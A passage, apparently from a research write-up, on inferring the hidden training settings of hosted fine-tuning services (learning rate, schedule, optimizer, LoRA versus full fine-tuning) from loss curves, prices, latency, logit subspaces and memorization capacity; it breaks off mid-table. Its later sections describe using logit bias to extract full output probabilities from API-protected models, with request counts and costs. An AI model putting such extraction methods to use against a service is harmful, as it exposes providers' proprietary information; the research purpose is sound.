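Gradient clipping, which *FAdam* (2024) describes as standard practice with Adam, breaks the cancellation in another way. On the first step, clipping divides every gradient by the same number, which doesn't affect Adam's update. On later steps, Adam averages gradients from several batches, which clipping may have scaled by different amounts. If two batches have overall gradient sizes of 0.5 and 2 and the limit is 1, clipping leaves the first alone and halves the second, so the second counts twice as much as the first in Adam's average instead of four times. If the company multiplies its loss by ten, the sizes become 5 and 20, clipping cuts both to 1, and the batches count equally. Training on identical examples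 mostly avoids this problem because their gradients change little from one step to the next.

The cancellation also suggests a test for the optimizer. The customer writes a conversation in which the assistant first copies a 90-token passage from the prompt and then gives ten random words. The customer saves this conversation in two files, one that gives the copied answer a weight of 0 and one that counts it. The model predicts the copied tokens almost perfectly, so counting them adds little to the total loss but averages it over 100 tokens instead of 10. This makes both the reported loss and the gradient about a tenth as large.

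Diluting the average loss tenfold makes the gradient a tenth as large, but Adam normalizes the gradient and so moves the weights as far as before. If the loss falls by 0.01 on the first step with the original file, it falls by 0.001 with the diluted one, only because the reported average is diluted. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so its step would also be a tenth as long, and the loss would fall by 0.0001. The test works only if the service averages the loss over tokens, and it can't distinguish Adam from other optimizers that normalize their gradients.

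### Probes for warmup and decay

A file of identical examples can also reveal the schedule. The customer uses random words as the answer so that the loss starts high, and sets a low multiplier so that the gradient stays about the same throughout. The loss then falls at each step in proportion to the learning rate at that step. The table shows the total falls over different parts of a 100-step job whose loss falls by 0.001 per step at the peak learning rate.

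| Schedule | Steps 1–10 | Steps 46–55 | Steps 71–80 | Steps 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 10-step warmup, then constant | 0.0055 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.0096 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 | 0.0006 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 0.0099 | 0.0051 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |

A constant learning rate gives a straight line. During a linear warmup the line bends downwards, because each step is larger than the last, and during decay it flattens out. Linear and cosine decay look alike at the halfway point and differ most, in relative terms, near the end.

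Adam without its correction for zero starting values would also bend the line. With the usual constants of 0.9 and 0.999, its steps would be 3.2 times the learning rate at first, 6.5 times at step 10 and 3.2 times at step 100 (calculated here). This rise and fall could be mistaken for a warmup followed by decay.

The main weakness of the probe is that the gradient shrinks as the model learns the example, which also flattens the curve. To distinguish this from learning rate decay, the customer can run the same file for 100 steps and for 200. At a constant rate, the two curves match for the first 100 steps, however much the gradient shrinks. If the schedule scales with the length of the job, they diverge. With linear decay, the loss has fallen by 0.038 after 50 steps of the short job and by 0.044 after 50 steps of the long one. The customer should set the batch size by hand to keep it the same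 in both jobs.

Splitting the training over two jobs gives another comparison. According to a reply in *Finetuning*, OpenAI's customers can start a job from an already fine-tuned model. The table compares one 200-step job with two 100-step jobs run in sequence:

| Schedule | One job, fall after 100 steps | Two jobs, fall after 100 steps | One job, fall after 200 steps | Two jobs, fall after 200 steps |
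|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50-step warmup, then constant | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The split run goes through a fixed warmup twice, so it ends with a higher loss. With linear decay, the learning rate summed over all steps is the same for both runs, but it follows a different path. The customer should check that the second job starts at about the loss where the first one ended, because a service may restart from the original model without notice, as Google's apparently did for one forum user. The new job also resets Adam's running averages, but when the examples are identical, Adam's bias correction compensates immediately.

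### Why LoRA can look like a warmup

A LoRA adapter also trains slowly at first, even at a constant learning rate. *ALLoRA* (Huang and Balestriero, 2024) points out that $A$ has no gradient while $B$ is at its starting value of zero, because changing $A$ then has no effect on the output. It also shows that dropout slows $B$'s growth away from zero. As $B$ grows, the same change in $A$ has a larger effect on the model. Thinking Machines describe this as an implicit schedule that raises the effective learning rate over the run.

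A toy adapter with one number in each matrix shows how long the build-up lasts. Let $a$ start at $a_0$ and $b$ at zero, and let every gradient keep pushing the product in the same direction. Adam moves $b$ by $\eta$ at each step, and $a$ by $\eta$ at each step after the first. After $t$ steps the product is

$$b_t a_t = \eta t\,\bigl(a_0 + \eta(t-1)\bigr)$$

so step $t$ changes it by $\eta a_0 + 2\eta^2(t-1)$. The first part is constant and the second grows. With $a_0 = 1/64$, a typical starting scale for a matrix with 4,096 inputs, and a learning rate of 1e-4, the change per step doubles by step 79. At 2e-4, it doubles by step 40.

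The customer can therefore use the multiplier to tell the two explanations apart. A warmup lasts the same number of steps at every multiplier, while the build-up in an adapter gets shorter as the multiplier rises. The customer would run identical examples at multipliers of 1 and 2, divide each fall in loss by the first fall in the same job, and compare the curves. If the curve for 2 climbs faster, the service probably uses LoRA. The size of the increase also helps, because between the first step and the tenth, the fall grows tenfold in a 100-step warmup but only 12% in the toy adapter at a learning rate of 1e-4.

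Some services combine the two effects, so neither pattern appears clearly. A company may also start $A$ at zero instead of $B$. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, found that starting $B$ at zero performs better on average, and their theory suggests this is because it allows higher learning rates. Companies are therefore more likely to start $B$ at zero.

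### Drops between epochs

When a job has several epochs, the training loss often drops suddenly at the start of each one. Howard and Whitaker described this in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), after training a model on science exam questions for three epochs. The loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second. They first suspected a bug in their training library, but other developers saw the same pattern in their own code, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They concluded that the model was memorizing examples after seeing them once.

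Their next experiment is more useful for finding a schedule. They trained for two epochs without reshuffling the data, and in each epoch the learning rate rose for the first 10% of the steps and then fell along a cosine curve. In the second epoch, the loss on the earliest batches barely improved, because the model had first seen them at a very low learning rate. The loss then fell sharply on batches from the high-rate period and rose again on the last ones, so the shape of the second epoch's loss curve roughly showed how the learning rate had changed during the first.

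A customer could look for the same pattern in a hosted job that trains for two epochs on varied examples. The pattern would appear only if the service keeps the examples in the same order in both epochs. If it reshuffles them, each batch in the second epoch mixes examples that the model first saw at high and low learning rates.

A loss curve without drops proves little. Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, a companion piece with training logs, notes that decaying the learning rate linearly over the whole job can smooth the drops away. In its test at a constant rate, training on 5,000 examples three times produced drops, while training on 15,000 examples once did not.

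The loss may also rise slowly within each epoch after the drop. This sawtooth is weak evidence for Adam. Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, found that it is strongest with Adam and weaker with RMSProp, a related optimizer, but that it also grew with larger models and with a lower $\beta_2$, and nearly vanished when the data kept the same order. They demonstrated it mainly on small BERT models trained from scratch, which are very different from a hosted chat model. A bigger danger is that a customer mistakes the rising loss for a change in the learning rate, which is a good reason to use identical examples.

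### Matching against reference runs

To infer an absolute learning rate from a loss curve, the customer needs many reference runs on the same probe file. The customer varies the learning rate, schedule and kind of fine-tuning across these runs to find which settings reproduce the hosted curve.

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) used a similar method on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The researchers trained 10,000 of these networks with different designs and settings, which took 40 days of computing on a single graphics processor. They then trained a second network to infer an unfamiliar classifier's settings from its answers to 100 images. It identified the correct optimizer out of three 72% of the time and the correct batch size out of three 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With specially designed images, these figures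 rose to 79% and 54%.

This shows that training settings can leave traces in a model's answers, but it is only modest evidence that they can be inferred in hosted fine-tuning. When the second network saw only the top answer for each image instead of the probabilities, its accuracy at identifying the optimizer fell to 36%, barely better than guessing. All the classifiers were trained with a learning rate of 0.1, so the experiment did not test whether the rate can be inferred. *DREAM* (2024) notes that the method trained its reference models on the same data as the target. A fine-tuning customer can train reference models on the same probe file, but not on the closed model's original training data.

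The biggest risk is that several settings match. Suppose a hosted job on identical examples shows a fall of 0.010 per step over its first few steps. For the open model, $G$ is 1,000 with full fine-tuning and 100 with a LoRA adapter. Ignoring the adapter's slight early build-up, the reference runs give:

| Reference run | Learning rate | Fall per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1e-5 | 0.010 |
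| Full fine-tuning | 1e-4 | 0.100 |
| LoRA | 1e-5 | 0.001 |
| LoRA | 1e-4 | 0.010 |

Full fine-tuning at 1e-5 and LoRA at 1e-4 fit equally well. Doubling the multiplier doesn't distinguish them, because both then predict 0.020. A longer job might, since the adapter's steps should grow, but full fine-tuning with a gradually rising rate could look the same. Running the longer job at two multipliers would distinguish these two cases, as described above. Even then, the estimate relies on the open model's $G$, so if the closed model's $G$ is half as large, the true rate is twice the estimate.

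The customer should keep every setting that fits the loss curve to within the noise, and repeat the comparison with open models of different sizes and families. The spread of the resulting estimates is only a lower bound on the error, because the closed model may differ from all the open ones.

Reference runs should use the hosted job's batch size. Thinking Machines' *SL hyperparams* gives a rule that, for small batches, the learning curve depends only on the learning rate divided by the square root of the batch size. A batch size of 8 at 1e-4 would then produce the same curve as a batch size of 32 at 2e-4 (calculated here). The guide warns that the rule doesn't always hold in fine-tuning, so matching the batch size is safer than using the rule to adjust for a different one.

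It is also better to match the whole curve than the final loss, because quite different learning rates can end at nearly the same loss. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study from the AI company Baseten, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine open models on four customers' datasets. Using one LoRA learning rate for every job raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning the rate for each job.

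The schedule can be just as hard to see. O'Neill and colleagues repeated part of the sweep on Qwen3-8B with a constant rate instead of cosine decay:

| LoRA learning rate | Result of a constant rate compared with cosine decay |
|---|---|
| 1e-4 | Better by 0.0175 on average |
| 3e-4 | Better by 0.0019 on average, with mixed results |
| 1e-3 | Worse by 0.0448 on average |
| 3e-3 | Final loss worse by 2.03 on average |

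At a learning rate of 3e-4, a customer couldn't identify the service's schedule from the final validation loss. At 3e-3, the constant-rate jobs ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 above those of their best checkpoints, a gap anyone would notice. A customer could therefore test for a constant rate by raising the learning-rate multiplier until training becomes unstable, although a decaying schedule at an even higher rate could also cause a sudden failure.

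### How much the unknown adapter widens the estimate

A simpler approach is to find the hosted model's best multiplier and assume it corresponds to the best learning rate for open models. However, the best rate differs between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the best LoRA rate is about 10 times the best full fine-tuning rate, rising to perhaps 15 times in short runs, where the adapter spends a larger share of the job building up. O'Neill and colleagues found a best rate of 1e-3 for LoRA and about 3e-5 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 33.

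They describe the ratio as loosely identified because the rates in their sweep were about a factor of three apart, and a finer grid could give a noticeably different ratio. The studies also used different schedules. Thinking Machines kept the rate constant, while O'Neill and colleagues used cosine decay, which halves the average rate and so allows a higher peak.

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a hidden size of 4,096, the formula in *SL hyperparams* gives a learning rate of 2.9e-5 for full fine-tuning and 2.9e-4 for LoRA. The full fine-tuning rate almost exactly matches the one from O'Neill and colleagues, but the LoRA rate is less than a third of theirs. A constant learning rate of 1e-3 did badly in their comparison, so the difference in schedule may account for much of the gap.

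Suppose, then, that a hosted model does best at a multiplier of 2. Taking 3e-5 as the best rate for full fine-tuning, the base rate could be any of the following (calculated here):

| Assumption | Best learning rate | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 3e-5 | 1.5e-5 |
| LoRA, ratio of 10 | 3e-4 | 1.5e-4 |
| LoRA, ratio of 15 | 4.5e-4 | 2.3e-4 |
| LoRA, ratio of 33 | 1e-3 | 5e-4 |

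The highest estimate is 33 times the lowest. If the customer knew that the service used LoRA, the range would shrink to a factor of about three. The optimizer also matters, since O'Neill and colleagues found that Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, worked best at about a third of AdamW's learning rate.

You also can't tell from the final loss whether the service uses LoRA. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

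### An informal figure from OpenAI

The closest thing to a published base learning rate for OpenAI's current service is in a reply in *Inconsistent Fine-Tuning Results*. The writer, who appears to work for OpenAI, says the company sets "a reasonable learning rate internally (like 1e-4)" and multiplies it by the customer's multiplier. A multiplier below 0.1, the writer adds, would make the actual rate at least ten times too low to be useful.

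With the common default multiplier of 2, a base rate of 1e-4 gives 2e-4, which is about seven times O'Neill and colleagues' best rate for full fine-tuning but close to the 2.9e-4 that Thinking Machines' formula gives for LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. The reply therefore fits LoRA better. However, the provider may have meant 1e-4 only as an example, and didn't say whether every model has the same base rate. This informal reply shouldn't count as a measurement.

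### Trying the probes where the settings are public

Before using any of these probes on a closed service, researchers could check them on one that publishes its settings. Qwen Cloud uses LoRA for all its fine-tuning jobs and documents the defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1e-4 |
| Schedule | Linear, with cosine and inverse square root as options |
| Warmup | First 10% of steps |
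| Weight decay | 0.01 |
| LoRA rank and $\alpha$ | 64 and 16 |
| LoRA dropout | 0.05 |

One researcher could choose the settings and run the jobs while another tries to infer them from the loss curves alone. Varying the learning rate at a fixed warmup length would test the proposed way of separating warmup from the adapter's build-up. Identical examples should give smooth curves with dropout at zero, but with dropout at 0.05, random noise should appear as the adapter grows. Comparing the two would show how much noise the probes can tolerate.

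## Evidence on adapters from prices, storage and output probabilities

Knowing whether OpenAI trains adapters would narrow the uncertainty in an estimate of its base learning rate from a factor of 33 to a factor of about three. Microsoft states that it uses LoRA on Azure, but OpenAI hasn't documented which method its own service uses. Outsiders have tried to infer the method from OpenAI's prices and from the cost of storing a full copy of the model for every customer. Output probabilities allow a more direct test, but a service may not provide the access needed to run it.

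### The missing storage fee

OpenAI's *GPT-4o fine-tuning* lists the August 2024 prices as $25 per million tokens for training, and $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for using the finished model. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* points out that customers pay for training and use but not for storing their models. The commenter considers this the strongest evidence that OpenAI uses LoRA or something similar.

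Adapters are certainly much smaller than full models. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(m+n)$ numbers. At rank 8, each of the model's 32 layers needs the following (calculated here):

| Matrix | Size | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
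| Attention key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 40,960 |
| Attention value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 40,960 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 4,096 × 14,336 each | 442,368 |
| Whole layer | | 655,360 |

The whole adapter has 21 million numbers and takes up 42 MB, about 1/380 of the full copy.

Even the full copy would cost little to store on disk, though. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, 16 GB costs 32 cents a month, which a company could easily afford. The storage argument is stronger for large models and small jobs. Suppose a model has 200 billion weights (OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size). One copy takes up 400 GB, and the checkpoints from the last three epochs would cost $24 a month to store. A job with ten examples of 100 tokens and ten epochs earns OpenAI 25 cents at the GPT-4o price, which would pay for less than eight hours of storage.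 OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models until it retires the base model, so it would lose money on every customer who ran such a job and then didn't use the model.

### Keeping the model ready to answer

Disk space is only part of the cost, as another comment in the LessWrong thread points out, because a model has to be in a processor's memory before it can answer. A company can keep small adapters in memory permanently, but it must either load each full copy from storage when a customer needs it or reserve whole sets of processors to keep it ready.

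For Llama 3 8B, the cost difference between a full fine-tuned copy and an adapter is much larger in processor memory than on disk. A processor with 80 GB of memory could hold the base model and either four full copies or about 1,500 adapters, ignoring the memory needed for the calculations themselves. At an assumed $2 an hour for the processor, keeping an idle full copy in memory costs about $290 a month, and an adapter costs less than a dollar (calculated here). A company that offered full copies to every customer would have to charge a hosting fee or unload idle models.

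Unloading an idle model should cause a delay that customers can measure. At an assumed 10 GB per second, a 400 GB copy takes 40 seconds to load and a 500 MB adapter takes 0.05 seconds. A customer could leave a fine-tuned model unused for a few weeks, send it a short prompt, and time the first token. Sending the same prompt to the base model would show how much of the delay comes from the network and from other users. This test is untried. A quick reply from the long-idle model would be good evidence that the service didn't load a full copy from storage, but a slow reply might only mean that the service had to find a free machine.

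### What prices can't show

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* gives no calculation to support its price-based guess about GPT-3. Curie, the largest model the paper fine-tuned on OpenAI's service, had an estimated 6.7 billion parameters. A full copy would be 13.4 GB and cost about 27 cents a month to store at the price assumed above, so the lack of a storage fee is only weak evidence that OpenAI used adapters for these models. The cost of keeping copies in memory is a better reason to suspect adapters.

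The price of training is even less informative. For each batch, full fine-tuning requires three calculations that take roughly equal amounts of computing: running the model forwards, passing the errors back through the layers, and working out each weight's gradient. LoRA avoids most of the last one, which saves about a third of the computing (calculated here). OpenAI's profit margin could easily vary by more than that between models.

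A company also doesn't have to charge what a job costs. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o fine-tuning, it gave every customer 2 million free training tokens a day on GPT-4o mini until 23 September 2024. Training still cost OpenAI money, so the training method can't be inferred from that price. Free storage could be another way to attract customers, with heavy users of fine-tuned models covering the cost of storing everyone else's.

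Storage could also be cheap without LoRA. In *Is the GPT 3.5 fine-tuning service prompt tuning?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks whether the service might leave the weights unchanged and learn a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors that the model reads before the customer's text. A hundred such vectors for a model like Llama 3 8B would take 0.8 MB (calculated here), a fiftieth of the size of the LoRA adapter. The reply is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the service works, but LoRA is a safe assumption.

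A company could also train every weight and store a compressed record of the changes. At one bit per weight, the record for Llama 3 8B would take up 1 GB instead of 16. Storage costs would then be closer to those of an adapter, but the lower learning rate used for full fine-tuning would still suit the service, because the compression happens after training. This makes it the most troublesome alternative for anyone estimating the base learning rate.

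### Accounts from people closer to the service

The most specific account of OpenAI's method comes from Alistair Pullen, who runs Cosine, a customer that trained GPT-4o on billions of tokens of programming data in partnership with OpenAI. In Latent Space's *Is finetuning GPT4o worth it?*, a podcast from August 2024, he says that OpenAI sizes each customer's LoRA adapter dynamically, up to a limit, because the service accepts files with as few as about 20 examples. Cosine had access to larger adapters than the public did because it had so much data.

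Pullen had worked with OpenAI's fine-tuning team and visited its offices the day before, so he was in a good position to know. His account is still second-hand and covers one model in one year, and his technical explanation is doubtful. He says a large adapter would learn nothing useful from a small dataset, but Thinking Machines found that adapters of different ranks learned at almost the same speed early in training. OpenAI may have had other reasons for using small adapters, such as saving memory.

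If Pullen is right about how adapters are sized, experiments that vary the amount of data are harder to interpret. Suppose a team fine-tunes one GPT-4o model on 100 documents and another on 10,000, and only the second changes its behaviour. The cause could be the extra documents or a larger adapter. Pullen adds that larger adapters required changes to the learning-rate schedule, so the hidden schedule might also differ between the two jobs. He also found it hard to tell whether a model had reached its own limit or had used up its adapter's capacity. Customers who can't consult an OpenAI engineer face the same problem when a model stops improving.

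OpenAI's wording is compatible with his account but doesn't confirm it. In April 2024, the company began offering large customers assisted fine-tuning, in which its staff help to train the model. *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* lists "parameter efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods at a larger scale" among the techniques that go beyond the ordinary service. PEFT covers methods such as LoRA that train only a small number of parameters. "At a larger scale" suggests that the ordinary service used PEFT at a smaller scale, but the sentence could equally mean that PEFT of any kind was one of the extras.

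In the forum thread *Fine-tuning strategy, full parameter tuning or LoRA?*, a researcher asked which method OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service uses. Someone replied that OpenAI wouldn't comment officially and recommended reading about PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO can train either an adapter or a whole model, so the suggestion did little to answer the question.

### A paper that states LoRA as fact

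Some papers state that OpenAI models were trained with LoRA, but the basis for the claim needs checking. In *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*, Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024) trained four models to write spreadsheet formulas. They list GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they fine-tuned through Azure, among the models trained with LoRA. Their only citation is Hu and colleagues' 2021 paper, which was published before the Azure service existed and so can't show how it trains models. The same sentence also lists Mistral 7B, an open-weight model for which customers can choose the training method themselves.

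The authors work at Microsoft, though, and may have known how Azure's service operated. They also report that GPT-3.5 trained on 16 A100 processors and GPT-4 on 24, which customers normally can't see. An A100 has at most 80 GB of memory, so 24 of them have at most 1,920 GB.

This allows a rough check on the method. Full fine-tuning with AdamW commonly needs 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for the two running averages. At that rate, 1,920 GB can hold at most 120 billion weights. If GPT-4 is at least as large as the biggest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, full fine-tuning would need at least 2,800 GB and wouldn't fit. LoRA would fit easily at 175 billion weights, since the frozen weights take up 350 GB and only the small adapter needs gradients and averages.

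These figures are calculations, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size. Microsoft could also have moved the averages into ordinary computer memory or stored them less precisely. Even so, the hardware is better evidence for LoRA than the citation, but only for GPT-4 on Azure in 2024. The 16 processors for GPT-3.5 could fully train a model with up to 80 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 may have had far fewer.

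### Looking for the change in the model's outputs

Prices and hardware only show which methods would be affordable. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proposes a test for traces of the training itself.

Before a language model chooses its next token, it summarizes the text so far in a list of $d$ numbers, $h$. It then multiplies $h$ by its last matrix, $W$, to get a score for each of the $v$ tokens in its vocabulary:

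$$\ell = Wh$$

The model then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. In a typical case $d$ is 4,096 and $v$ is 100,000. Every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the 4,096 columns of the last matrix, $W$, so the scores can vary in only 4,096 independent directions. These combinations form a subspace that $W$ alone determines, and no prompt can produce scores outside it.

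A toy model with three tokens and a single number for $h$ shows why this helps:

| | Last matrix | $h$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1, 2, 3) | 2 | (2, 4, 6) |
| After training only the earlier layers | (1, 2, 3) | 3 | (3, 6, 9) |
| After training the last matrix | (1, 2, 4) | 2 | (2, 4, 8) |

Training the earlier layers changes the scores but keeps them in the ratio 1:2:3, so they stay in the toy model's subspace, whereas training the last matrix breaks the ratio. A customer can make the same comparison with probabilities by taking the logarithm of each and subtracting the average, which recovers the scores apart from a constant added to all of them.

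Finlayson and colleagues tried this on checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open-weight models. An output from the 70-million-parameter model at step 120,000 of its training fitted the subspace of that checkpoint, but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. They didn't test a hosted fine-tuned model, but they listed what different results would imply:

| Change between two versions of a model | Interpretation |
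|---|---|
| Neither the scores nor the subspace changes | No update |
| The scores change but the subspace doesn't | A changed hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| The subspace changes in a low-rank way | LoRA |
| The subspace changes | Full fine-tuning |

For LoRA, they considered an adapter that adds its correction, $BA$, to the last matrix, $W$. Given outputs from before and after training, they would try to express both using the same $W$ and a small $BA$. They left finding an efficient algorithm for this to future work.

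Counting dimensions might be enough to detect such an adapter without finding $B$ and $A$. This method is worked out here and untested. The customer collects 4,096 independent outputs from the original model, which together span its subspace, then adds 100 outputs from the fine-tuned model. Each new list of scores is an old combination plus some mixture of the $r$ columns of $B$, so the adapter can add at most $r$ dimensions:

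| Training of the last matrix | Dimensions added by 100 new outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 |

Noise would make small ranks hard to detect. When Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found about 4,600 dimensions. They thought the true number was 4,096, since model designers usually choose powers of two, and that errors in some outputs added the other 500 or so. At the same error rate, about 8 of the customer's 100 new outputs would add a dimension even without training. A rank-8 adapter would then look like no change, while full fine-tuning would still stand out. The customer could measure the noise directly by adding 100 new outputs from the original model instead.

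Short jobs are also a problem because they barely change the last matrix. Full fine-tuning would still add all 100 dimensions in theory, but some might be too small to distinguish from rounding errors. A researcher could find out how long a job needs to be by first running the test on an open-weight model, with its probabilities rounded as a hosted service would round them.

Most known models with GPT-3.5's estimated width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning of a model that size needs about 112 GB, which would fit on two A100s. GPT-3.5 may have had more parameters in total if it used only some of them for each token, but Singh and colleagues' 16 processors are no evidence that Microsoft used LoRA for it.

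### Why most adapters would be invisible

LoRA adapters often leave the last matrix, $W$, unchanged. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices in their experiments, and the 42 MB adapter calculated above doesn't cover $W$ either. Such an adapter changes $h$ but not $W$, so the fine-tuned model's outputs stay in the original subspace. The published interpretation of this result is a changed hidden prompt or partial fine-tuning. A soft prompt would produce the same result, as would training every matrix except the last.

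The test is therefore better at ruling out full fine-tuning than at confirming LoRA. If the subspace clearly stayed the same after a long job, the service can't have trained the last matrix noticeably. An adapter would be the simplest explanation, and the learning rate estimate would shift accordingly. If the subspace changed in hundreds of directions, Pullen's account would be wrong for that model, unless the adapter on the last matrix had a rank in the hundreds.

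A control job with a near-zero learning rate, if the service allows one, could rule out the hidden prompt as an explanation. A prompt that the service adds to all fine-tuned models would affect the control too, so any difference between the control and a normally trained model would come from training. This use of the control is untested.

### The access the test needs

Services normally return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Finlayson and colleagues got around this with logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Suppose the service returns the top five tokens. The customer raises four unlikely tokens by a bias $\beta$, which lifts them into the top five next to the token $j$ that was originally the most likely. The original probability of a raised token $i$ is then

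$$\log p_i = \log p'_i - \beta - \log p'_j + \log p_j$$

where $p'$ stands for the probabilities with the bias. If $\beta$ is 10, $\log p'_i$ is −0.8, $\log p'_j$ is −1.2 and $\log p_j$ is −0.5, then $\log p_i$ is −10.1, a probability of about 1 in 24,000. Each request reveals four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests for a single prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, at early 2024 prices:

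| What the service returns | Requests per output | Cost of the whole subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the top five tokens | 25,000 | $512 |
| The same, but varying at random between four versions | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Only the most likely token | 800,000 | $16,384 |

Results from OpenAI's service did vary at random, possibly because different machines computed them slightly differently. The estimate of 800,000 requests per output may be too low because it allows only eight per token. A search that halves the range with each request would need about 27 per token to reach the same precision, or 2.7 million per output (calculated here).

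Testing for an update should cost much less than these totals because the customer doesn't need the whole vocabulary. Any 5,000 tokens are enough to check whether an output fits in a subspace of 4,096 dimensions with room for 100 more. That cuts the number of requests to a twentieth, which lowers the cost to about $26 for the original model in the cheapest case (calculated here). Newer models may have more dimensions and higher prices.

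The cheapest version of the test may no longer be available. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a similar attack at about the same time, and Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's response appeared to rely on the slow method being too expensive to use. Removing logit bias would block every known version of the test, but customers who use it to suppress unwanted words would lose that option.

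Anyone planning the test in 2026 should check access on both the base model and a fine-tuned one, since a service may treat them differently. The check takes two requests. The customer asks for the most likely tokens after a short prompt, then repeats the request with a large bias on a word that makes no sense there. If the word appears in the second list with a high probability, the fast method works. If the word appears in the answer but the listed probabilities haven't changed, the service calculates them before applying the bias, and only the slow method will work. An average probability for the whole answer, which Labunets and colleagues obtained from Vertex AI, is not enough for the fast method.

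## Evidence from memorization and changed behaviour

Customers who can't get output probabilities can still prompt a fine-tuned model and measure what it has learned from its outputs. The number of random strings it can memorize depends partly on adapter size, and how often it shows a newly trained behaviour depends partly on how much fine-tuning changed the weights. Both also depend on other hidden settings, so the measurements need controls.

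### How much an adapter can hold

A model can predict ordinary text by knowing the language, but it can predict a random string only by storing it. A token drawn at random from a list of $V$ tokens carries $\log_2 V$ bits of information, where one bit is the result of a coin flip. Suppose a file has $N$ such tokens and an adapter can store at most $C$ bits, fewer than the file contains. However long the job trains, the average loss per token can't fall below

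$$L_{\min} = \ln V\left(1-\frac{C}{N\log_2 V}\right)$$

If each token is drawn uniformly at random from a list of 131,072, it carries 17 bits, and guessing gives a loss of 11.8 nats. A file of such tokens with twice as many bits as the adapter can hold would leave a loss of at least 5.9 (calculated here). Full fine-tuning can store hundreds of times as many bits as the adapter, so in principle it could bring the loss close to zero.

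To choose the size of the file, the customer needs to know how many bits an adapter stores per trainable parameter. Thinking Machines took a figure of 2 from Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work on synthetic facts rather than measuring it. Tan, Du and Feng measured adapter capacity in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026). Their method came from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), in which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on random tokens and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

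Tan and colleagues trained adapters on frozen models instead. Each string had 64 tokens from a list of 2,048, or 704 bits. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, they found the following capacities after 256,000 steps:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
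| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The figure of 2 is therefore reasonable but at the low end. It isn't a universal constant, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different family of models trained on random labels.

At 2 bits per parameter, the 21 million parameters of the rank-8 adapter for Llama 3 8B would hold about 42 million bits, or about 2.5 million random tokens at 17 bits each. One pass over those tokens would cost about $62 at GPT-4o's launch price of $25 per million tokens (calculated here), but filling the adapter would take far more than one pass. OpenAI's maximum of 50 epochs would cost about $3,100. A 500 MB adapter, which might suit a much larger model, has about 250 million parameters and would need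 a training file twelve times as large.

Customers also upload text rather than tokens, so neighbouring random tokens can merge into different ones when the service splits the text again. Choosing words at random from a list of 4,096 common ones, each a single token with its leading space, would avoid most of these merges. Each word would carry only 12 bits, so the file would need 3.5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

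### Telling a full adapter from weak training

The loss can also level off far above zero because the job trained too little. With a low learning rate or too few epochs, the weights don't move far enough to store the strings. If the learning rate then decays to zero, the curve flattens at the end and looks as if it has reached a limit.

Tan and colleagues' results for a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open-weight model with about half a billion weights, show how misleading a short job can be:

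| Random strings in the file | Share of the bits stored after 2,000 steps | After 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
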